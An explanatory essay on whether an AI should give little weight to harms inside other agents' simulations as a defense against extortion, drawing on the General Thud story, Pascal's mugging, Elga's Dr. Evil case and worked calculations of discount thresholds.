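# Discounting harms inside simulations as a defense against simulation-based threats

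## How simulated victims can be used to threaten an AI

In a simulation-based threat, the threatener says it will harm beings inside a simulation it runs unless the target gives way. The threatener might be a hostile AI, a government or a criminal group with enough computing power. In the cases that matter for AI design, the target is an AI that cares about the welfare of minds wherever they are. If such an AI believes that a rival will otherwise torture a very large number of simulated people, its concern for them is a reason to give way. One proposed defense is to build the AI to give little or no weight to what happens inside other agents' simulations, so that a rival would gain little or nothing by torturing simulated people.

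There is no known case of a simulation-based threat by or against a real AI, and nobody has yet simulated a human mind. The literature consists mostly of philosophy papers and forum arguments, nearly all about invented cases. Such cases can show how an AI with given values would respond if certain assumptions held, but they provide little evidence of how likely those assumptions are.

Here, a simulation is a computation, run by an agent, that reproduces a world or a mind in enough detail to stand in for it. Base reality is the world that is not itself simulated. One example on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, is an AI that tries to predict human behavior by building models of people so detailed that they are conscious and suffer through whatever scenario it tests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this "mindcrime" in his book *Superintelligence*. The suffering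 in this example is a by-product of research, but *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the book, describes how an AI might also simulate beings that matter morally for blackmail, or to make outsiders unsure whether they are themselves inside the simulation.

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by an agent's own values. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, describes a rational agent as one that picks the action with the greatest expected utility. Suppose an AI of this kind assigns a utility of minus one to every death. A one-in-ten risk of fifty deaths then has an expected utility of minus five, so the AI would accept up to five certain deaths to remove the risk. If the risk comes from a threat, that limit is the threatener's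 leverage, meaning the largest loss the target would accept to stop the threatener from carrying out the threat.

### General Thud and the black spheres

A short comic story published online in 2011 presents both the problem and the proposed defense. General Thud's assistant, Fred, wakes him to say that aliens have landed and that Earth must surrender. Thud looks out of the window and sees no war machines. The invaders are 2,376 black spheres, two inches across, which do nothing except compute. Fred hands him one, and it crumbles to sand in his hand. Fred wishes Thud hadn't destroyed it, because the aliens have promised to build two more in the outer solar system for every one that humans destroy.

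Some years earlier, a few people had copied their brain states into a computer and put the data on the internet. The aliens picked it up from an unencrypted wireless link. They have made a trillion copies of these people and will torture the copies in simulations until humanity marches all its citizens into death camps. They have sent videos and engineering diagrams, and Fred's colleagues have used the diagrams to confirm that the torture is real. Earth has only ten billion citizens, and Fred thinks the torture is far worse than death, so he concludes that total utility would be much greater if humanity surrendered. Thud yawns, fires him and goes back to bed.

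The story then moves to a therapy session. Fred now works as a short-order cook and has nightmares about the copies. Thud also knows that they are suffering, but does not care. When Michael, the therapist, asks whether Fred has always cared about simulated people, Fred says that he cared only about himself as a teenager and that the concern "just sort of happened" as he grew up. He can find no logical inconsistency in Thud's position. He also admits that he would prefer the aliens not to have this power over him, and that it seems wrong for a few thousand spheres that turn sunlight into heat to be able to wipe out a species. Michael gives him a written procedure for changing his preferences and leaves him to decide whether to use it.

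If Fred follows the procedure, his nightmares stop and Earth has one less adviser who favors surrender, but nothing changes for the people in the spheres. This makes Fred uneasy before he can explain why, and when Michael first suggests the change, he protests that he does not want it. Someone who cares about the victims will count a future in which he has stopped caring as a loss, at least if his concern would ever have led him to help them. An AI's designers can build in this indifference before the AI exists to object. That avoids Fred's reluctance, but it leaves open whether he was right about the people in the spheres.

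The dilemma doesn't strictly require a simulation. Readers of the story pointed out that the aliens could have grown human clones, or kidnapped most of humanity and threatened the rest. But simulation makes hostages easier to create, for reasons that Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest "very tentatively" in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They propose that two runs of the same conscious program contain twice as much experience as one, and that a program running twice as fast has the same experience in half the time. A threatener could therefore multiply its hostages by copying a file, and make them suffer more in the same amount of time by using faster chips. It could also do this inside a privately owned machine, where no one else would see it. They add that where minds are software, piracy can amount to kidnapping, which is roughly how the aliens got their victims.

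An older case involves far more victims. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents more than 7.6 trillion threes high. Yudkowsky's concern is an AI that assigns higher probabilities to hypotheses that shorter programs can state. A short program can specify even a number this large, so the probability of the stranger's story shrinks far more slowly than the number of victims grows, and the expected number of deaths stays enormous. A person would dismiss the threat, but an AI that strictly maximized expected utility would pay. Yudkowsky said he had not solved the problem.

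One commenter replied that no machine can simulate even one person. This is a fair remark about present hardware, but the argument works with any probability above zero. A better objection is that paying might be as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, in which case the two possibilities cancel out. Others answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance, and with numbers this large even a slight difference is enough to favor paying. Thud's aliens don't have to rely on tiny probabilities, because they have supplied evidence. For a designer, a threat with good evidence and a merely large number of victims is arguably more serious, since an AI could not dismiss it by distrusting tiny probabilities.

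### Hostage threats and location threats

Thud and Fred both know that they are outside the spheres. Theirs is a hostage threat: a simulation-based threat in which the victims are others and the target knows it is outside the simulation. An AI might receive one like this:

> "I am running ten million people on my servers, and you may inspect the code.
> Give me control of the power grid by noon, or I start torturing them."

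In a location threat, the AI, or the person threatened, may itself be one of the simulated victims:

> "I have made a thousand exact copies of you, and each is reading this message. Every copy that refuses me will suffer for a century. Are you sure you are not a copy?"

Indifference to the victims is no defense against the second message. The philosopher Adam Elga shows why in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), using a physical duplicate instead of a simulated one. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, ready to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has built a duplicate of him in a replica of his base. The duplicate's experiences match his at every moment, including the experience of reading this message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if the duplicate surrenders and torture him otherwise.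 Elga argues that even if Dr. Evil does not care what happens to duplicates, he can no longer be sure he is not the duplicate, so he ought to surrender to avoid the risk of being tortured himself.

Dr. Evil's memories cannot tell him whether he is the original, because the duplicate has the same ones. Elga also argues that he should be equally confident in the two possibilities. Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al overnight and toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads. If it lands heads, they let only Al wake, and if it lands tails, only the duplicate. Whoever wakes has Al's memories and no news about the coin, so his confidence in heads should stay at 10 percent. Now suppose both men wake however the coin lands, and let *p* be the confidence Al should have that he is Al. If he then learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he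 is the duplicate, his confidence in heads would be 0.1*p* / (0.1*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)). He would have the same evidence about the coin as the man who wakes alone, so this should also equal 10 percent, which happens only when *p* is one half.

Elga's principle covers only people who exist in the same world and cannot tell which of them they are, so it doesn't support taking every story about brains in vats seriously. A threatener who relies on it has to convince the target that the copies exist, and merely raising the possibility is not enough. Elga is also uneasy about what his conclusion implies. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by stocking his base with hundreds of brains in the same mental state as his, each due for torture if it *did* surrender. The Force could respond with thousands, and he with millions, and the fate of the Earth would depend on what Elga calls a "brain race".

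The defense therefore takes a different form against each threat. Against a hostage threat, a designer can have the AI multiply harms inside other agents' simulations by a harm discount, δ, between 0 and 1. If δ is near zero, the threat to the ten million people on the servers has little effect on the AI's decision. This discount does little to protect an AI that has received the second message, because if it is a copy, the harm will fall on the AI itself, in what looks to it like the real world. Against that threat, the designer has to change how much the AI cares about being right in such worlds. The AI multiplies the value of a whole possible world by a realism weight, *r*, also between 0 and 1, which is lower the more simulated that world appears.

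### Threats and offers

An AI that ignored every conditional proposal would be safe from threats but unable to trade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, threats and offers have the same logical form, since both announce that one party will bring about some consequence if and only if the other acts in a certain way. A robber demands "your money or your life", but a pharmaceutical company with a life-saving drug could propose the same exchange. Most philosophers since Robert Nozick, who wrote an influential analysis of coercion in 1969, have distinguished threats from offers using a baseline, which is how things would have gone without the proposal. A robber's victim who refuses to hand over her wallet ends up worse off than the baseline, while a customer who turns down a package holiday does not.

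The baseline is easy to find when everyone agrees on what is normal. Nozick's best-known hard case is a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. Nozick uses the baseline the target prefers, and the slave prefers the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* describes a case where the same test selects the usual course of events instead of the moral one. A dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands a disagreeable task as well. Morally he should sell nothing, but the addict prefers the old arrangement, so Nozick counts the new demand as a threat.

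A reader of the Thud story reached a similar test, in which the target of a threat would rather the other party had never been able to make it. Suppose you ask a noisy neighbor to turn down his music, and he agrees to do so for ten dollars. He might play it loudly because he loves loud music, or because he wants people to pay him to stop. Either way, you can put up with the noise or pay ten dollars for silence. If the music lover had been unable to bargain, you would still have had the noise, with no way to buy relief. But a neighbor who played music only to be paid to stop would have had no reason to make any noise, so you would rather he had been unable to bargain.

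Under the neighbor test, whether a proposal is coercive depends on why the nuisance exists, not only on whether the target dislikes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith proposes to change the habit for a fee. The philosopher Michael Gorr, who judges coercion by the target's preferences, accepts that this is coercion. Under the neighbor test, it is an ordinary offer as long as Smith watches television because he likes it.

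Thud's aliens clearly fail the test, since they torture the copies only to make humanity surrender. An agent that tortured simulated people for its own pleasure, but would stop in exchange for something, would be making an offer, however repellent, and accepting it might reduce suffering. But an agent could acquire a taste for torture precisely so that it could later be rewarded for stopping. To tell whether the proposal was a threat or a trade, the target would need to know how the agent acquired that taste, which may have happened long before the two parties met. Any policy of refusing threats while still accepting trades has this problem.

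### Whether caring about minds is a bargaining weakness

The case for discounting simulated harms rests partly on the claim that an AI that cares about simulated minds has much less leverage in bargaining than one that doesn't. Consider a paperclip maximizer, a stock hypothetical AI whose only goal is that as many paperclips as possible exist. It can create and torture simulated people on its own hardware, which the caring AI will want to prevent. The caring AI has no obvious equivalent threat. Simulated paperclips are presumably not paperclips, so the maximizer would not care if a million of them were destroyed.

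The usual reply, that a paperclip maximizer can be threatened too, is correct, but the maximizer is still less vulnerable than the caring AI. An opponent could threaten to melt the maximizer's existing paperclips, or refuse to make paperclips that it would otherwise have made. To melt existing paperclips, the opponent has to reach them, perhaps across defended territory. If it makes new paperclips at home and melts those, the maximizer is no worse off than before. If it tortures victims at home, however, it adds something that the caring AI counts as bad in itself.

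An agent has this weakness when it disvalues something that others can easily produce where the agent can't stop them. An agent that hated heaps with a non-prime number of pebbles would have it, since aliens could pile up such heaps on their own planet and send photographs. So would a paperclip maximizer that counted a bent paperclip as worse than none. An agent that cares about minds is vulnerable because it disvalues suffering, which computers might one day produce in bulk.

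Some forum participants doubt that the imbalance matters. They argue that two agents' utilities have no common scale, so the number of hostages on each side does not measure bargaining strength. In their view, what matters is how each side's readiness to refuse affects what the other chooses to propose. This is a reasonable objection to counting hostages, but it does not show that a caring AI would do as well as an indifferent one. Indifference to simulations would not protect an AI from threats in general either, because any agent that cares about something can be threatened. Thud is unmoved by the torture of a trillion copies, but he would presumably respond if the aliens threatened the ten billion citizens he is supposed to protect.

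Even against simulation-based threats, a change of values protects an AI only to the extent that others believe it worked. If the aliens suspect that Fred's therapy did not fully work, and they need very little computing power to run a trillion copies, they may decide the threat is worth trying. Fred would then refuse without distress, but the copies would still suffer.

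## Deciding which harms count as simulated

The harm discount applies to harms inside other agents' simulations, so a designer has to decide which harms count. A woman lying in bed with electrodes in her brain might see and feel only a fantasy game running on someone else's computer. If a fault in the game burns her simulated hand, the pain occurs in a brain that is not simulated. The philosopher David Chalmers, in Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, calls someone in her position a biosim, a biological being connected to a simulation. A pure sim is someone whose brain is also part of the simulation.

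There are at least five plausible rules. Each is a condition under which the AI multiplies a harm by δ:

- Computer rule: the victim's mind runs on a computer.
- Operator rule: the victim's mind is a computation that an agent other than the AI is running.
- Editing rule: someone outside the victim's world can rewrite both the victim's mind and the victim's surroundings at will.
- Physics rule: the world the victim experiences departs from the known laws of physics.
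- Purpose rule: another agent brought the harm about in order to influence the AI.

The computer rule has to apply to the victim's mind rather than the victim's surroundings, or the AI would discount the pain of the woman in bed. The purpose rule has to say "another agent" because an AI builds planning models to influence its own decisions. It also has to refer to the harm rather than the victim, since a threatener can torture someone who already existed for other reasons.

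Six cases show the differences, assuming the pain is equally severe in all of them. In the first, a neighbor attacks an upload, a person whose scanned brain now runs as software. She lives in a city of uploads on a hosting company's servers, where residents can travel across the city instantly. In the second, a threatener steals a copy of her and tortures it in a simulated cell to make the AI give way. In the third, another threatener breeds human clones off-world and tortures them for the same reason. In the fourth, the AI plans how to win over an official and models him in such detail that the model is conscious and suffers. In the fifth, a plague strikes the civilization inside a historian's ancestor simulation, which *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* describes as a complete simulation of human history or one of its possible variations. In the sixth, the victim is the woman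 playing the fantasy game, in which she can fly.

| Case | Computer rule | Operator rule | Editing rule | Physics rule | Purpose rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload in a city of uploads | Discounted | Discounted | Discounted, if the host has full access | Discounted, because of instant travel | Full weight |
| Threatener's tortured copy of the upload | Discounted | Discounted | Discounted | Full weight, if the cell is realistic | Discounted |
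| Clones bred off-world to be tortured | Full weight | Full weight | Full weight | Full weight | Discounted |
| Model of a person in the AI's own planning | Discounted | Full weight | Discounted | Discounted, if the model simplifies his world | Full weight |
| Civilization in an ancestor simulation | Discounted | Discounted | Discounted | Full weight, if its physics is accurate | Full weight |
| Person in base reality wired to a virtual world | Full weight | Full weight | Full weight | Discounted, because she can fly | Full weight |

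### Hardware and ownership

The computer rule weakens threats against the tortured copy, but it also discounts every other harm an upload can suffer. When the neighbor attacks the original upload, the AI gives her pain as little weight as the copy's, although nobody is using her to threaten anyone. A dying man who had his brain scanned to survive would lose nearly all claim on the AI's help once the scan was running. Few people who regard uploads as people would accept this. People who think software can't suffer would, but an AI that shared their view wouldn't need the discount, because it would ignore the threat anyway.

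It is also unclear what counts as running on a computer. In one LessWrong argument, a participant denied that simulated people could be harmed as physical people can. Another asked whether that would hold for a computer made of organic cells. The first replied that carbon was irrelevant and that a person had to be made of matter instead of information. But the same participant later granted that a robot controlled by a perfect brain simulation would be as sentient as one with a real brain. If so, connecting the tortured copy to a robot would make it a victim who counts, even if the computation behind its pain stayed the same.

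The rule may cause a worse problem in the AI's own planning. Arbital's *Mindcrime* warns that an AI could end up running conscious models of people even for mundane tasks, such as working out what the writer of a toaster oven's instructions meant, and might run many of them for each living human. An AI following the computer rule would have almost no reason to avoid making these models suffer.

Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* proposes a more cautious test for an AI's internal models. The test must return 1 for anything that is a person, and may return either 0 or 1 for anything that isn't, so a 0 guarantees that no person is present. An AI could therefore discount, without moral risk, harms to anything that gets a 0. This wouldn't defend against a competent threatener, whose simulated victims would be people and so would always get a 1.

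The operator rule gives the AI's own models full weight, which is its main advantage over the computer rule. But the AI could avoid giving them full weight by paying another agent to run them. The upload's weight would also depend on who hosts her. If the AI took over the city's servers from the company, her injuries would count for much more, though nothing in the city had changed. If the AI already owned the servers, the easiest way to reduce the suffering it counts would be to sell them.

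### Control and physics

The editing rule is meant to capture something that seems special about simulations, which is that whoever controls the computer can change anything inside, including the laws of nature. A jailer has a lot of power over a prisoner but can't give her new memories or make her cell a mile wide.

As a guide to what matters, though, the rule is backwards, because it gives the least weight to the victims who are most completely in someone else's power. It could also discount harms to physical people, since a superintelligence with good enough surgical tools could rewrite a biological brain too. A threatener could get around the rule by running the copy on tamper-proof hardware that accepts only one instruction, to stop when the AI surrenders. The threatener could then no longer edit the copy at will, so the copy would have full weight. The threat would also be more credible,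 because the threatener could not relent.

The physics rule has to refer to the world the victim experiences, because a server obeys the laws of physics whatever it is computing. The rule therefore discounts the pain of the woman in the fantasy game, even though she has an ordinary human brain. It also gives full weight to the tortured copy if its cell is realistic, so the threatener can avoid the discount by making the cell realistic.

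A realistic simulation needn't take the threatener much computing power. Chalmers distinguishes a global simulation, which reproduces a whole universe in detail, from a local one, which reproduces only part of it and needs far less computing power. Local simulations tend to fail at the edges. In the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, the simulators have built only Southern California, and a man who tries to drive to Nevada sees the mountains turn into thin green lines. A simulated prisoner in a windowless cell wouldn't see such a failure, because he couldn't reach the edge or look out at it.

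An ancestor simulation has more places where its physics is incomplete. Its operators might leave the far side of the moon unfinished until someone inside sends a spacecraft there, and it would be odd if the victims of a simulated plague mattered less because of that. The AI's designer could allow for small departures from known physics, but a threatener could then build simulations that stay within the allowance. Stuart Armstrong has proposed using known physics to weight whole possible worlds when the AI is unsure which world it is in, and it may be more useful for that purpose.

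### Experiences and accomplishments

Another argument for taking simulations less seriously comes from a LessWrong thread about an idea of Rolf Nelson's. Nelson proposed that people could deter a future rogue AI by committing to simulate such AIs if humanity survived. A simulated AI that attacked humanity would fail to get what it wanted, so a real one that couldn't tell whether it was simulated might hold back. One participant said that the right answer to someone who threatens to torture your simulated copies is "Bring on the torture!", and thought it peculiar to give in to such threats.

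The participant based this on a distinction between what they called solipsistic benefits and accomplishment benefits. Solipsistic benefits are experiences, and a perfect simulation preserves them. Flying in a simulation can be as much fun as flying outside one. Accomplishments depend on what a person has really brought about, and a simulation may not preserve them. Someone who enjoys a daydream while their body starves is still starving. The participant counted pleasure as the clearest example of an experience and power as an accomplishment, and thought being a good friend was probably an accomplishment too. They argued that winning outside a simulation is more important than winning inside it, because the simulation depends on the hardware that runs it.

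This is a good reason to care less about simulated victories, but it doesn't support discounting simulated torture. Pain is an experience, so by this distinction a perfect simulation preserves it. The participant said the issue was strategic position, not whether simulated people have moral worth. They were willing to endure torture for a more important goal, which is different from thinking that other people's torture hardly matters. When someone else in the thread read the idea as a general discount, in which an agent maximizes real utility plus 0.001 times simulated utility, the participant called this a "generous misinterpretation".

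Even an accomplishment inside a simulation can be real. The rogue AI in the thread wants only to complete a certain computation. Another participant pointed out that if a simulated AI completes it, real hardware has run every step, so the computation is complete. The first participant replied that "computing" might have to mean storing the result in a particular physical medium. That would rule out the simulated version, but only by giving the AI a more specific goal than the one in the example.

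Chalmers goes further in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), arguing that the objects in a simulated world are real. He is tempted by the view that life there is roughly as good as in an unsimulated world with the same structure and corresponding minds, though he allows that the unsimulated world might have some added value, perhaps from nature. On this view, friendship depends mainly on whether the friend has a mind, and less on what the friend is made of. A designer could still modestly discount simulated accomplishments, but this would not weaken the threat the aliens made to General Thud, because they threatened to inflict pain.

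### Moving to physical victims

If a designer adopts the computer rule anyway and sets δ very low, the threatener can switch to victims the rule doesn't cover, such as clones. It could also grow human brains and wire them to a simulated torture chamber, which would keep some of the convenience of simulation. Arbital describes a similar problem when designers forbid an AI to run one class of models. The AI's next best option is likely to be just outside the forbidden class, and may be just as bad.

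Physical victims would take more resources to sustain than software ones. Godfrey-Smith (2023), discussing whether we might be living in a simulation, argues that any setup with biological people needs a lot of resources because someone has to feed them. He complains that *The Matrix*, in which machines farm humans for electricity, makes no sense in energy terms for this reason. He thinks a simulation could include large numbers of people only if they were just software. Chalmers likewise notes that the supply of brains is limited and that connecting them may be tricky.

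The difference in cost limits how much the discount can achieve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a simulated victim costs $1 a year and a clone costs $10,000. For $10,000, a threatener can have ten thousand simulated victims or one clone. If δ is 0.001, the ten thousand count as ten, so the threatener still gets more from simulation. Once δ falls below 0.0001, they count for less than one clone, so the threatener switches to clones, and lowering δ further gives no more protection. In general, the threatener switches when δ is less than the cost of a simulated victim divided by the cost of a physical one.

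How much the extra cost deters a threatener depends partly on how often it has to pay. *Implicit extortion* gives a condition for extortion to be profitable:

> payment efficiency × destructive efficiency > ε

Payment efficiency is the threatener's benefit from the action it wants, divided by what that action costs the target. Destructive efficiency is the damage to the target, divided by what it costs the threatener to inflict. ε is the fraction of the time that the target doesn't comply and has to be punished. If payment efficiency is 1 and the target AI complies 99 times in 100, extortion is profitable even if each dollar's worth of damage costs the threatener almost $100. Clones are less attractive for extortion than this suggests, because the threatener probably has to breed and feed them before it can make a credible threat, and it bears that cost even when the AI complies.

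A threatener could also threaten a few clones along with a trillion simulated victims. The discount would remove most of the leverage from the threat to the simulated victims, but none from the threat to the clones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which proposes giving an agent a harmless extra goal for threateners to target, similarly warns that a threatener might attack both the new goal and the original one.

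### Discounting harms because they are threats

Under the purpose rule, this substitution doesn't work, because the clones and the tortured copy are both made to suffer to influence the AI. The rule also gives full weight to the upload in her city, the AI's planning models and the victims of the plague. Of the five rules, it comes closest to covering only the harms that make the AI vulnerable.

But this discount no longer depends on simulation, since it would also apply to a bank robber's hostages. One reader of the Thud story similarly objected to the whole debate, comparing the question of whether to care about simulations to deciding when to cross a road by whether the minute is a prime number. The reader thought Thud should ask whether being ready to surrender makes such ultimatums more likely, just as a pedestrian should look at the traffic lights.

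Under the rule, the AI would care less about the clones' pain because of the torturer's motive. Few people would accept this, since the clones are living humans. A person on hunger strike also causes harm to influence someone, and most people would not think that the striker's suffering therefore counts for almost nothing.

The discount would also affect decisions other than whether to surrender. If δ is 0.001 and a threatener is torturing ten thousand clones, the AI will put as much effort into rescuing them as it would normally put into rescuing ten people. A rescue gives the threatener nothing it wants, so the AI has no strategic reason to limit its effort. The AI needs a reason to refuse the demand, but the purpose rule makes it care less about the victims in every decision.

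### Hidden and mixed purposes

To apply the purpose rule, the AI has to know why a harm is happening, just as it would when using the neighbor test to tell threats from offers. For the purpose rule, it has to determine whether the threatener would have caused the same harm to someone the AI didn't care about.

An open threat such as "surrender or I start the torture" mostly settles this question. A subtler threatener would make no demand. *Implicit extortion* describes a threatener that causes damage when the target does something it dislikes, so that the target gradually learns from experience to do something else. An AI might notice only that some historian's simulations contain more misery whenever the AI votes a certain way. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that reliably detecting threats may be a critical problem, and it would be hard here.

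Even modest doubt about a harm's purpose removes most of the discount. If the AI believes with probability *p* that a harm is a threat, the average weight it gives the harm is *p*δ + (1 − *p*). If a threatener makes the AI 10 percent confident that its torture is research, *p* is 0.9. With δ at 0.001, the weight is then about 0.1, and it would still be 0.1 if δ were zero. The threatener could recover its full leverage with about ten times as many victims, which is easy if it can copy files.

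Purposes can also be mixed, or change over time. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* warns that research simulations have dual-use potential, which their designers and users tend to underestimate. Suppose the historian would have let her plague kill a thousand people purely for research, but lets it kill nine thousand more when she learns that the AI will pay her to stop. The AI should give full weight to the first thousand deaths and discount the other nine thousand. In practice, it would see ten thousand deaths, and the historian would have every reason to say that her research required all of them.

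The opposite deception is possible too. A sadist who wanted to be left alone could send the AI an absurd ultimatum before each act of torture. He would have tortured his victims anyway, so their pain should count in full. But if the AI believed the ultimatum was sincere, it would discount their pain and be less likely to help them.

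## How large the discount on simulated victims must be

Suppose an AI knows that it is outside the simulation and has correctly worked out which harms to discount. Its answer to a hostage threat then depends on two losses. If it refuses, N simulated victims each suffer a harm h, which the AI multiplies by δ. If it complies, it loses L. It gives in when

> δNh > L

The left side is the threatener's leverage. Both sides must be in the same unit, such as deaths. The rule assumes that the victims will certainly suffer if the AI refuses and will certainly be safe if it complies. If complying lowers the chance of torture only by *q*, the leverage is *q*δNh. If the AI thinks torture is equally likely whether or not it complies, *q* is zero and it will refuse whatever δ is.

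L, the AI's loss from giving in, can be much larger than the demand itself. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when threats are worth making, points out that giving in encourages others to make threats, so a $10,000 ransom may cost the victim far more than $10,000. The larger L is, the less the AI has to discount the victims to refuse.

### General Thud's threshold

For Thud's aliens, N is a trillion tortured copies and L is the deaths of Earth's ten billion citizens. If being tortured is as bad as dying, h is 1, and Earth should refuse if δ is below 0.01. If torture is 100 times worse than death, h is 100, and δ has to be below 0.0001.

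The table shows the effects of other values of δ if torture is 100 times worse than death. The aliens had 2,376 spheres, so each was running about 420 million copies. The last column assumes that no sphere could run more than that.

| δ | Leverage from a trillion copies | Copies needed to force surrender | Spheres needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 trillion deaths | 100 million | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 trillion deaths | 10 billion | 24 |
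| 0.0001 | 10 billion deaths | 1 trillion | 2,376 |
| 0.000001 | 100 million deaths | 100 trillion | 237,600 |
| 0 | None | No number is enough | No number is enough |

With any fixed discount factor δ above zero, the aliens just need more copies, L/(δh) in total. At a δ of one in a million they need 237,600 spheres, which are two inches across and would all fit in a shipping container. The aliens could also keep their trillion copies and torture each of them for a hundred times as long, since leverage depends on N multiplied by h. Against Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people, no discount that a designer could write as an ordinary decimal would make any difference.

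Smaller demands are harder to resist. With δ at one in a million, the threat to the trillion copies no longer justifies exterminating humanity, but it still carries as much weight as 100 million deaths. The aliens could demand 50 million citizens and get them, then come back the next year for more. To refuse a demand for even one life, Earth would need a δ below one in 100 trillion. Extermination is easier to refuse, especially if future generations count. If a trillion people would otherwise be born later, surrender would be about a hundred times worse, so δ could be about a hundred times larger.

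### When making more victims stops paying

A designer might settle for making threats unprofitable. Let c be the cost of creating and running one copy, V the value of the ransom to the threatener, and *p* the chance that the threat succeeds. The threatener needs L/(δh) copies, which cost cL/(δh), and can expect to gain *p*V. The threat loses money when the cost is greater than the expected gain, which happens when

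> δ < cL / (*p*Vh)

Suppose a threatener demands control of a power grid, and the AI expects that handing it over would kill 1,000 people. The grid is worth $1 billion to the threatener, the threat has an even chance of working, each copy costs $1, and torture is 100 times worse than death. With these invented figures, the threshold for δ is one in 50 million. At that value, the threatener needs 500 million copies, which cost $500 million, exactly what it expects to gain.

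The threshold is proportional to the cost of a copy. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, δ has to be a tenth as large, so a designer who fixes δ when building the AI is relying on a guess about the future price of computing. The threshold is also low when the ransom is worth a lot to the threatener and giving it up is a small loss to the AI.

In the power grid example, though, no value of δ would be low enough, because the threatener can switch to clones. Eleven clones would outweigh the 1,000 lives and cost $110,000 at $10,000 each, so a threatener who expects to gain $500 million would still profit. The threat would be unprofitable if clones cost more than $50 million each. A discount on simulated harms can therefore make a threat unprofitable only if the same threat would already be unprofitable with physical victims.

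### Bluffing and paying later

The cost condition assumes that the threatener creates all the copies before the AI answers. A bluffer creates none, and can claim a quadrillion victims as easily as a thousand. The AI's best protection against a bluffer is to doubt the story, which lowers *q*. If δ is lowered instead, the bluffer just claims more victims. A designer could have the AI count only victims whose existence it can check, as Fred's colleagues did with the aliens' diagrams. That would force a bluffer to spend something. But the AI may find it easier to check that a threatener owns enough servers than to check what they are running. If the threatener reuses the servers against one target after another, each threat costs it little more than electricity.

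A threatener can also mean what it says but wait for a refusal before creating the copies. It then pays for them only when the threat fails, and the condition becomes

> δ < (1 − *p*)cL / (*p*Vh)

If the threat works 99 times in 100, this threshold is a hundredth of the earlier one.

An example in *Factors of extortion scenarios* shows the same effect with money. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can pay $500 to destroy all of Bob's money, and she threatens to do so unless he sends her $1,000. If she had to spend the $500 before asking, she would profit on average only if Bob gave in more than half the time. Because she spends it only when he refuses, she profits on average if he gives in more than a third of the time, even if she always carries out the threat.

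But waiting makes a threat less believable, because once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gets her nothing, except perhaps a reputation for keeping her word. A threatener can show that it is serious by carrying out part of the threat. The aliens could torture a thousand copies and threaten to torture a trillion. If every copy takes the same resources to run, the demonstration takes a billionth of the resources needed for the full threat.

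### Zero weight, tie-breaking and caps

Setting δ to zero is the simplest way to make sure that no number of copies is enough. But the AI would then have no reason to help simulated people, even when it would lose nothing by helping. It would let a trillion of them be tortured rather than spend a cent, and it would rent its spare servers to the torturer for a profit.

A designer who finds this too harsh could let simulated harms break ties. The AI would rank its options by everything else it cares about and consider simulated harms only when two options were exactly equal. It would then flip a switch to stop the torture only if doing so sacrificed nothing else it cares about. But flipping the switch takes a little time and energy that the AI could use for something else, and an AI that estimates consequences precisely would notice. In practice, it would behave almost exactly like an AI with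 a δ of zero.

The designer could loosen the rule by treating options as tied if they differ by less than, say, a dollar. A threatener could then demand 99 cents a million times. The AI's preferences could also go in a circle. Suppose it can let some torture continue for free, halve it for 60 cents or end it for $1.20. It prefers halving the torture to doing nothing, and ending it to halving it, because the options in each pair are less than a dollar apart. But it prefers doing nothing to ending the torture, because ending it costs more than a dollar.

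Another approach is to cap the total weight of all simulated harms. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a broader version, which cuts off an AI's whole utility function at some level so that no threat can push it lower. If the cap on simulated harms were equal to 1,000 deaths, the AI would never sacrifice more than 1,000 lives to prevent them, however many simulated victims were threatened. The AI could still care about simulated people as much as anyone else until the harms reached the cap, after which additional victims would count for nothing. If one sadist was already torturing enough simulated people to reach the cap, the AI would have no reason to stop a second sadist from torturing a billion more.

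A commenter on *Change utility, reduce extortion* pointed out that a threatener can get around a lower limit on the AI's utility by first letting that utility rise very high and then threatening to take the gain away. If the AI caps how much simulated harms count, the threatener could simulate a trillion blissful people and threaten to switch them off. The designer would need to cap how much simulated happiness counts as well.

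### Giving less weight to extra copies

A discount could also grow with the number of copies of the same person. Suppose the first copy counts fully, the second counts for half, the third for a third, and so on. A trillion copies of one person would then count as about 28 people. Even if each copy suffered something 100 times worse than death, the threatened harm would count as about 2,800 deaths, far too few to justify killing ten billion people.

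Whether this is fair to the copies depends on whether identical copies add to the harm. In one forum discussion, a participant thought that torturing a virtual person who runs on three computers in lockstep, like those on the Space Shuttle, is no worse than torturing one who runs on a single computer, and that exact copies count only once. The writer whose scenario they were discussing disagreed, holding that a person with vastly more copies has vastly more moral weight. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold that a second run doubles the experience, which also supports counting every copy.

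The first participant added that torturing one unique person is worse than torturing all but one of a group of exact copies, because the unique person is certain to suffer while each copy has some chance of being spared. Others replied that a copy stops being identical to the rest as soon as the torture begins. This is a good reply to the argument about chances, but it doesn't settle how to count a thousand copies who all suffer in exactly the same way.

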